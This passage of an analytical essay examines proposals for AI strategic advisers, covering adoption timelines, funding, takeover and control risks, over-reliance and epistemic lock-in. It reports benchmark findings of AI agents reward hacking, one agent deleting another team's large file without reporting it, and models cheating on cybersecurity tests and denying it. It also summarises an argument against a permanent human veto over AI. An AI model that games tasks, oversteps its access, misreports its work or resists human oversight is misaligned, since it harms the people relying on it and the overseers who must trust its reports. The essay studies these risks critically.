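He disagreed more about performance. He replied that well-run companies use many good practices and that their leaders are good at focusing on key problems when it is useful to them. If they don't use explicit probabilities, he thought, it is probably because such techniques aren't that valuable at the top level. He expected businesses to be fairly efficient at adopting AI that helped them make a lot of money.

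This is a good answer for strategy that makes money, and Gooen was careful to separate performance from oversight. But the two kinds of advice would then spread at different speeds. A company would quickly adopt an AI intellectual that found it new customers, and could keep ignoring one that advised it to delay a profitable model.

A founder who had spent six months on similar tools said their startup had tried to sell its system to top executives as a way of "aligning" the managers below them. That pitch should have appealed to the executives, since they were the buyers, but potential customers weren't very excited, and the startup switched to making AI agents easier to interpret. One startup's early sales experience is weak evidence, but it fits the commenter's view better than Gooen's.

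### The adoption timetable

Gooen expects AI intellectuals to improve gradually, as self-driving cars have. Cars began with basic driver assistance, and each new feature was useful long before full autonomy. Today's research tools would likewise move on to drafting and analysis, and people would learn from experience when to trust them.

The car analogy is more convincing about capability than about trust. A driver finds out within seconds whether the car stays in its lane, but a board can't tell that quickly whether strategic advice was good. Experience will therefore teach the board much less about whether to trust the advice.

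Gooen guessed that if transformative AI were five years away, AI intellectuals might need three of those years to become capable enough and gain institutions' trust. His essay dates from February 2025, so they would be ready in early 2028 and have two years to be useful before transformative AI arrived.

Newer forecasts leave less time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project predict that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level of ability that would surely count as transformative.

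If transformative AI did arrive at the end of 2027, Gooen's three years would end about two months too late. His 60% figure puts the date earlier, in October 2026, because 60% of the 34 months between his essay and transformative AI is about 20 months. On that schedule, institutions would already trust AI intellectuals. Capability may well have kept up, at least in short-term forecasting. Trust is harder to speed up, because a forecast about next year takes a year to check however fast the software is.

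The new date is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues changed their minds within three months. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Before that, even the group's most bullish member had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. If the earlier view is closer to the truth, Gooen's three years could still be enough.

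Faster AI research could also speed up the development of AI advisers. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that automated research and development could produce strong epistemic tools in a short time. However, the human judgement used to train or design these tools would become disproportionately expensive as everything else was automated. If the tools did arrive quickly, leaders would have to decide whether to trust them at about the time they most needed the advice.

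For this reason, Finnveden wanted developers to impress AI companies and governments with early demonstrations, so that they would start to invest and prepare. He was more hopeful about adoption than the history of human forecasting might suggest. He guessed that forecasting techniques never gave outsiders enough of an advantage to beat experienced professionals, who were slow to change their habits. He argued that AI developers already measure their systems numerically, and that AI will eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that organisations will have strong reasons to switch. This argument is plausible for the long run but less reassuring if the most important decisions come in 2027.

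### Is the work neglected?

Gooen's essay attracted little discussion. On the Effective Altruism Forum it received two comments, Sanjay's question about testing and Gooen's reply. On LessWrong, Gooen wrote that he was disappointed by the lack of attention and the downvotes. One reader there stopped at a paragraph that looked as though an AI had written it. Gooen said he had written the piece himself, edited it with a language model and then put key parts back into his own voice. The reader rejected the essay because of how it sounded and never got to the argument, which is a small example of the problem an AI intellectual would face.

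In the essay, Gooen noted that people rarely discuss AI intellectuals or AI wisdom. He suspected that their stated objections aren't their real reasons, and that the lack of interest comes from deeper intuitions nobody has spelled out. He may be right, but this is hard to test. A simpler explanation, based on his own arguments, is that readers who agree that strategic advice changes few decisions may reasonably decide to work on something else. In the comments he was less sure of the cause, and allowed that readers might have disagreed or found the post poorly written.

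A quiet reception for one post is weak evidence of neglect, and funding is a better guide. In the discussion of *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen said that raising funds had not been easy, even though QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million. Most effective altruist funders now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. Two had been interested in work like his, the FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving, which had a forecasting fund, but both efforts closed fairly quickly. The FTX fund closed because the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, so its closure isn't evidence about the merits of the field. Gooen thought that money from Anthropic might help but hadn't seen that happen yet.

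According to the same announcement, he left because he had felt constrained by his computing budget, had become more concerned about short timelines, and judged that AI safety work at Google DeepMind had a higher expected value for him than continuing QURI. He had worked mostly alone for the last year. QURI will keep Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost online and has enough committed money for at least four years of basic maintenance. It has no full-time staff and plans no new research.

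Gooen's decision to change jobs counts against the idea that a very small nonprofit is the right place for this work. He warned in 2024 that if language models improved much faster than the software around them, the only useful work might be inside the large AI companies. He now says stronger models have made it less clear that Squiggle could support a large company. Finnveden also suggested that epistemic projects might do better inside frontier AI companies, close to unreleased models and to the people whose decisions matter. Gooen has moved to such a company, though he describes the new job only as AI safety. His decision does not refute the proposal itself, because he was comparing two jobs for one person, he remains excited about the area, and QURI never had the resources to build a full AI intellectual and see whether anyone listened to it.

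Others are continuing to work on related tools. Ben Goldhaber, who has served on QURI's board, works with Oly Sourbut at the Future of Life Foundation. Writing in a personal capacity in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, they propose a "full epistemic stack", a shared set of tools for tracing claims to their sources. One layer would record where information came from, another would map the evidence for each claim and what critics have said about it, and a third would help users decide what to believe. A reader of a news article, or more likely the reader's AI assistant, could follow a claim back through its citations to the original data. The stack is less ambitious than an AI intellectual in one respect, because it leaves more of the judgement to the user, but it could also give an AI intellectual much better material to work with.

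Forethought is also active, so the tools are less neglected than when Gooen wrote his essay. Getting people to use them has received less attention. Goldhaber and Sourbut write that "the biggest challenge is plausibly distribution and uptake", but leave it for a later post. Finnveden considered the spread of AI-produced information, and appropriate trust in it, at least as important as better capabilities, but he too wrote much more about capabilities.

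## Whether it is safe to build and rely on

Gooen argues that AI intellectuals are relatively safe because building them doesn't require a particularly scary advance. But there are two risks, either of which could occur without the other: work on these systems might bring dangerous AI closer, and their advice might harm the people who take it.

### Speeding up dangerous AI

A reader on LessWrong liked the idea of AI that people respect more than Wikipedia, but worried that strategic ability might be the last ability AI needs to take over the world. The reader suggested building something more passive, with enough authority to replace academia as the main judge of what counts as knowledge. Such a system could assess whether a study of a new drug is sound, but it would have to avoid most of the questions Gooen cares about, which are about what a company, government or foundation should do.

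Gooen replied in the comments on *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that others, including benwr, had said similar things. He named the view "strategic determinism" and reconstructed it in five steps:

1. Strategic thinking is the main bottleneck in AI progress.
2. It is quite uncertain when, or whether, anyone will solve it.
3. Human choices could make that happen much sooner or much later.
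4. Soon after someone solves it, humanity's future is more or less set, and people can no longer change it much.
5. Strategic thinking makes AI far more capable, mainly because AI can then improve itself. A firm with sole access to it would probably gain a decisive advantage.

Gooen thought this was too simple. He expects language models to get better at different parts of strategy over a long period, with limited benefits along the way. Better strategy might suggest better research directions, but he doubts that these would help much at first. He also thinks developers can get many of the gains without giving models general strategic skill. They can use narrow reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at one kind of task. A coding system trained this way may already plan well enough for its work. The coding and finance systems he calls "idiot savants" would be powerful without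 being strategic.

Events have supported Gooen's view that strategy isn't the main bottleneck in AI research. METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress in a year when language models only matched a rule-based program at Civilization V, so AI evidently didn't need to be great at strategy to speed up research. But the reader had claimed that strategy was the last step, not that it was the main bottleneck. Once AI can write the code and run the experiments, choosing the right experiments may be most of the remaining work, and better strategy would then matter much more than it does now.

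Gooen advised builders to look for the best ratio of reward to risk. He suggested that they could aim for slow, expensive systems, prefer methods that don't require large general gains in language models, and restrict the result to tool AI. They could also design for people they trust, and needn't publicise the work much outside their own community. Slowness and expense are weak protections, since they tend to disappear as software improves. Restricting a system to answering questions is better, but a good answer to a question like "Which experiment should we run next?" speeds up AI research even if a human runs the experiment.

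In his 2024 notes, Gooen thought it unlikely that better epistemics would mainly accelerate AI. For that to happen, companies would have to get smarter about making AI without getting much smarter about making it safe. But safety is in their own interest, and groups that could stop them would be getting smarter too. He conceded as a crux that AI developers might be much better than everyone else at using the new tools, and that the tools might neither convince them to work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims people intend) nor help them do it. He wrote that this could be a really bad outcome. It is plausible that developers would be much better at using the tools, because AI companies have the strongest models and the most practice with them.

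In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden suggests a way to reduce the risk. He distinguishes AI that helps people understand and predict the world (forecasting, policy development and philosophy) from AI that helps them build new technology (coding, robotics and AI research). He suspects, but is not confident, that it is good for the first kind to be ahead of the second, because new technologies can cause accidents or be misused.

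Finnveden thinks developers can advance one without the other because building usually gives quicker and clearer feedback from experiments, allows more precise mathematical models, divides more easily into specialised parts, and is less political. He admits there are exceptions to all four. Still, a method for correcting political bias in policy forecasts would probably help a chip designer very little.

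Gooen's sample questions about health measures and systems of government clearly count as understanding. AI strategy is harder to classify, because Gooen wants an AI intellectual to choose which safety research to prioritise, and a system that does this well could probably also choose which research would make AI more powerful. So Finnveden's distinction gives the least protection in the use Gooen most wants.

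### The 2x argument

Against the belief that a trustworthy AI intellectual is inherently dangerous, Gooen compares it with the people whose advice it would replace:

1. Many people already defer to human intellectuals on strategy, although those intellectuals have significant limitations and biases.
2. It is plausible that AI could be about twice as effective as the best of them while also being safer to take advice from.
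3. Such "2x AI intellectuals" would be at least as good as human experts at identifying dangers in later AI.
4. So people who moved their trust to these systems would probably be in a strictly better position than they are now.

Gooen adds that "100x AI intellectuals" might not be safe, especially if they arrived quickly. He advises building the 2x system first and using it to help decide the next step. He also suspects there may be no real choice, since a world radically changed by AI might need much better thinking to avoid going badly wrong.

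Human advice is the right comparison, and it is a low standard. But a system that is "twice as effective" on average may not be "strictly better", which would require it to be no worse in any respect. It could be twice as good at most strategic questions but worse at judging whether its own successor is safe. The argument also assumes that someone has already established the system's reliability, and the best evidence so far is about forecasts that resolve within months.

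Even a system that really is more reliable than any human expert can leave the world worse off if everyone uses it. Suppose five AI companies each ask a different expert about a planned model, and each expert has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.20⁵ = 0.032%

Suppose all five companies now switch to the same AI intellectual, which has a 10% chance of missing the flaw. Each company has halved its risk, but the chance that nobody catches the flaw has risen from 0.032% to 10%, about 300 times as high. Real experts read the same blogs and make some of the same mistakes, so the true gap would be smaller. Still, the experts would do as badly as the AI only if all five missed the flaw together 10% of the time.

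The obvious remedy is to keep consulting humans as well. In the comments on *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, Gooen said he would trust a decision that both AI and humans recommend more than a decision that only the AI or only the humans recommend. This is safer than relying on the AI alone, provided the humans form their own view before they see the AI's.

Gradual scaling is also good advice, and it has a precedent in his 2024 notes, where he wanted developers to use each tool to judge whether to improve it further, and to stop if the answer was no. But small errors add up. Six doublings take a 2x system past 100x. If the adviser at each stage has a 95% chance of judging the next stage correctly, the chance that all six judgements are correct is

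0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

Human experts might well do worse, which is Gooen's point. A one-in-four chance of a bad approval would still be alarming.

### How AI systems behave

The premise that AI could be safer to take advice from than human intellectuals is partly testable. Gooen expected AI systems to soon outperform them on measures such as honesty and transparency. Results from 2026 vary greatly from system to system.

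The security startup Gray Swan runs a benchmark for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, cheating in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

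This measures how a model behaves on tasks, not whether its advice is honest. A model that never games a scoring system might still tell a chief executive what they want to hear. That habit is called sycophancy, and Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test that comes closer to measuring honesty, checking whether five frontier models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. All five did, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, but warns that such behaviour could mislead users when success is hard to verify. The success of strategic advice is hard to verify. Human intellectuals haven't taken these tests, so the results don't settle whether AI is safer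 than they are, but they do show that a buyer can't assume it is.

### Over-reliance

In 2024, Gooen himself warned that people might rely on AI too much, treating it as a guarantee of good governance and no longer paying attention. Flawed tools could then do more harm than healthy skepticism would have. He answered that developers must be clear about the tools' limits, and that better AI reasoning could help people decide how far to rely on it. He said that whether the benefits outweigh the overconfidence is an empirical question.

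*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the terms researchers use to study reliance. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly. By this standard, someone who always follows an adviser that is right 90% of the time will usually do well, but over-relies whenever the adviser is wrong.

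Experiments suggest that people are bad at judging when to rely on AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five studies in which people could answer questions or say they didn't know. The AI advice was usually wrong, yet just having access to it nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses. People gave wrong answers more often and felt more confident. In two of the studies they chose whether to see the advice, and in another it appeared by default. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people asked for less advice and gave more accurate answers, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI.

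The advice in these studies was much worse than an AI intellectual's ought to be, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how people would do with a good adviser. It is more worrying that people stopped saying "I don't know", because that is often the right answer to a strategic question. This also makes human experts less useful as an independent check, since an expert who would have admitted ignorance may instead confidently repeat the AI's answer. The effect of rewards is more encouraging for Gooen's proposal, because it suggests that people with money at stake would be more careful.

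Relying on AI too much may also lead people to rely on it even more. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, participants described no longer evaluating what AI produced and then relying on it more and more. Some felt ashamed of this, and the researchers think such feelings left them with less reason to break the habit. Because the study is qualitative, it can't show how common this pattern is. Still, Gooen expects people to learn from experience when to trust AI, whereas these students seem to have learned to stop evaluating its output.

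### Advice that nobody can check

One reader of the governance essay objected that neural networks are mostly black boxes. If an official makes racially biased decisions, others can question the official and examine the reasons, but when an algorithm produces unequal results, they may be unable to tell whether the cause was bias or, in the reader's example, the 21 other factors in the model. A corrupt government could also train a network to favour one side and present it as neutral. The reader added that human decisions pass through many people, which limits the damage from any one person's flaws.

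Gooen replied that humans are often black boxes too, with "huge and gaping flaws", and that he wanted AI to assist them, not replace them. He also suggested having language models write conventional software to a formal specification, so that people could trust the software without trusting the model. That could work for a formula that allocates school funding, but it won't work for Microsoft's strategy, because nobody can write a formal specification of a good strategy.

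A reader of the 2025 essay offered a better defence, noting that people can rerun an AI with different inputs and read its reasoning. A board could ask an AI to assess its chief executive, then ask again with the name and sex changed to see whether the verdict differed, whereas a human consultant would remember the first answer. The reader allowed that written reasoning is incomplete, though it probably reveals more than people usually get from a human.

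*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, a prize-winning entry in an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, takes the worry about hidden reasoning further. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views on important topics by intuition. Intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify, and the reasons people give for them are often invented afterwards. The essay's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network picks out strong-looking moves immediately but gives no reasons for them, while another part searches through possible continuations step by step. The essay recommends that early advanced AI be superhuman at careful reasoning, which people can check, and so be more like the philosopher Peter Singer than the Dalai Lama, while humans go on supplying the moral intuitions.

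This is a good argument for the numeric models that Gooen favours, but those models still depend on intuition. Anyone can check the multiplication in a model of whether to fire a chief executive, but its estimate of a 40% chance that a successor would do better is still a judgement, which the system might be unable to explain fully. AlphaGo also needed both search and intuition, since search alone would have been far too slow. A careful reasoner can show which numbers come from intuition, so that people can test them against its forecasting record.

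### Delegation and control

Gooen considers the fear of "losing control" more semantic than substantive. Few people worry about the electrical engineering inside their computers, and leaving it to experts has served them very well. He expects AI to make strategic choices similarly straightforward, so future generations may think as little about the details of government as people now think about how a refrigerator works.

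The analogy works when people agree on the goal. Everyone wants a refrigerator to keep food cold, and the owner of a bad one soon notices and can buy another. A health minister who asks how to divide a budget between elderly patients and children has no such agreed goal. Two honest AI systems could agree on every medical fact and still recommend different budgets because they weigh the patients differently. Whoever chose the weights has made the political decision, and the minister may not know it was made. Gooen's complaint is mainly about the phrase, and he accepts that it matters whether delegation benefits or harms people. He also wants research into overconfidence and into AI that secretly schemes.

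The issue is more than semantic, because one proposal goes much further. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a personal guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The AI would first have to be aligned, coherent, highly intelligent, good at philosophy, willing to change its values, and tested on lower-stakes work such as running a company. Ideally, an early handoff would also be reversible. But Bentham's Bulldog opposes a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

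A beginner and Carlsen both want to win at chess, and the rules define winning. In ethics, the veto might be the only thing protecting what people want. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and counts it in favour of handing over, because humans would probably ignore good advice about, for example, the suffering of wild animals. A handoff would then matter most where people would have refused. Someone can reasonably think this would be a better world, but it is a loss of control in the ordinary sense.

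Control can also shift between humans. A reader of the governance essay pointed out that politicians depend on thousands of officials to supply information and carry out policy, and thought this makes politicians more accountable and stops some truly horrible ideas. Gooen was unconvinced, saying that in his experience small bureaucracies often behave better than large ones, and startups get worse as they grow. The reader answered that successful startups have been selected for good leadership, while governments haven't and so need their checks. Gooen said he was proposing to augment these institutions, not dismantle them, and might even want more people in government.

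That answer is only partly reassuring. If an AI intellectual only gave advice, officials would still be the ones carrying out policy, and they could refuse. But a leader with a private source of good analysis would no longer need the officials' analysis, and could more easily ignore a department that said a plan would fail.

### Epistemic lock-in

All of this assumes that people would choose the more accurate adviser. Less than three weeks after his essay on AI intellectuals, Gooen's *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (2025) described a future in which most people do not. He labels it speculative fiction, and it assumes that humanity broadly succeeds at alignment.

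In the sketch, by 2028 the American right and the far left each have their own reasoning system, and people in the middle use a third with the worldview of a fairly normal citizen. The most accurate system, DR-BAYSIAN, appeals mainly to hedge funds and a few technical academics. It is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and a rival has become very good at making its own users distrust DR-BAYSIAN. People let their systems bet against each other, and at first DR-BAYSIAN wins a good deal of money. Then all the systems come to agree about precise, near-term facts. On everything else, the losing systems develop worldviews in which the bets don't matter or nobody can test the claims. They race to recruit the undecided, and most people end up permanently attached to one system and eventually hand it their resources.

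Gooen offers no evidence that this will happen, and calls it an incredibly rough outline. But the mechanism is plausible, and it raises two problems for his proposal. Forecasting contests, the best test of an AI intellectual so far, would no longer distinguish good systems from bad ones, because all of them would do well on questions that resolve soon. He also advises making the system slow, expensive and little known for safety, which would make it like DR-BAYSIAN, the system that hardly anybody uses.

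Much depends on whether AI is better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. In 2024, Finnveden thought one test had shown a significant advantage for the truth, at least with the models of the time. He suggested that independent evaluators publish reports on how truthful AI systems are, and that organisations with different political affiliations each train their own truth-seeking AI and see where the answers agree. A conservative might believe a conservative institution's AI when it agreed with a liberal institution's AI. Such institutions would have to exist early, because in Gooen's sketch undecided people are much easier to win over than committed ones.
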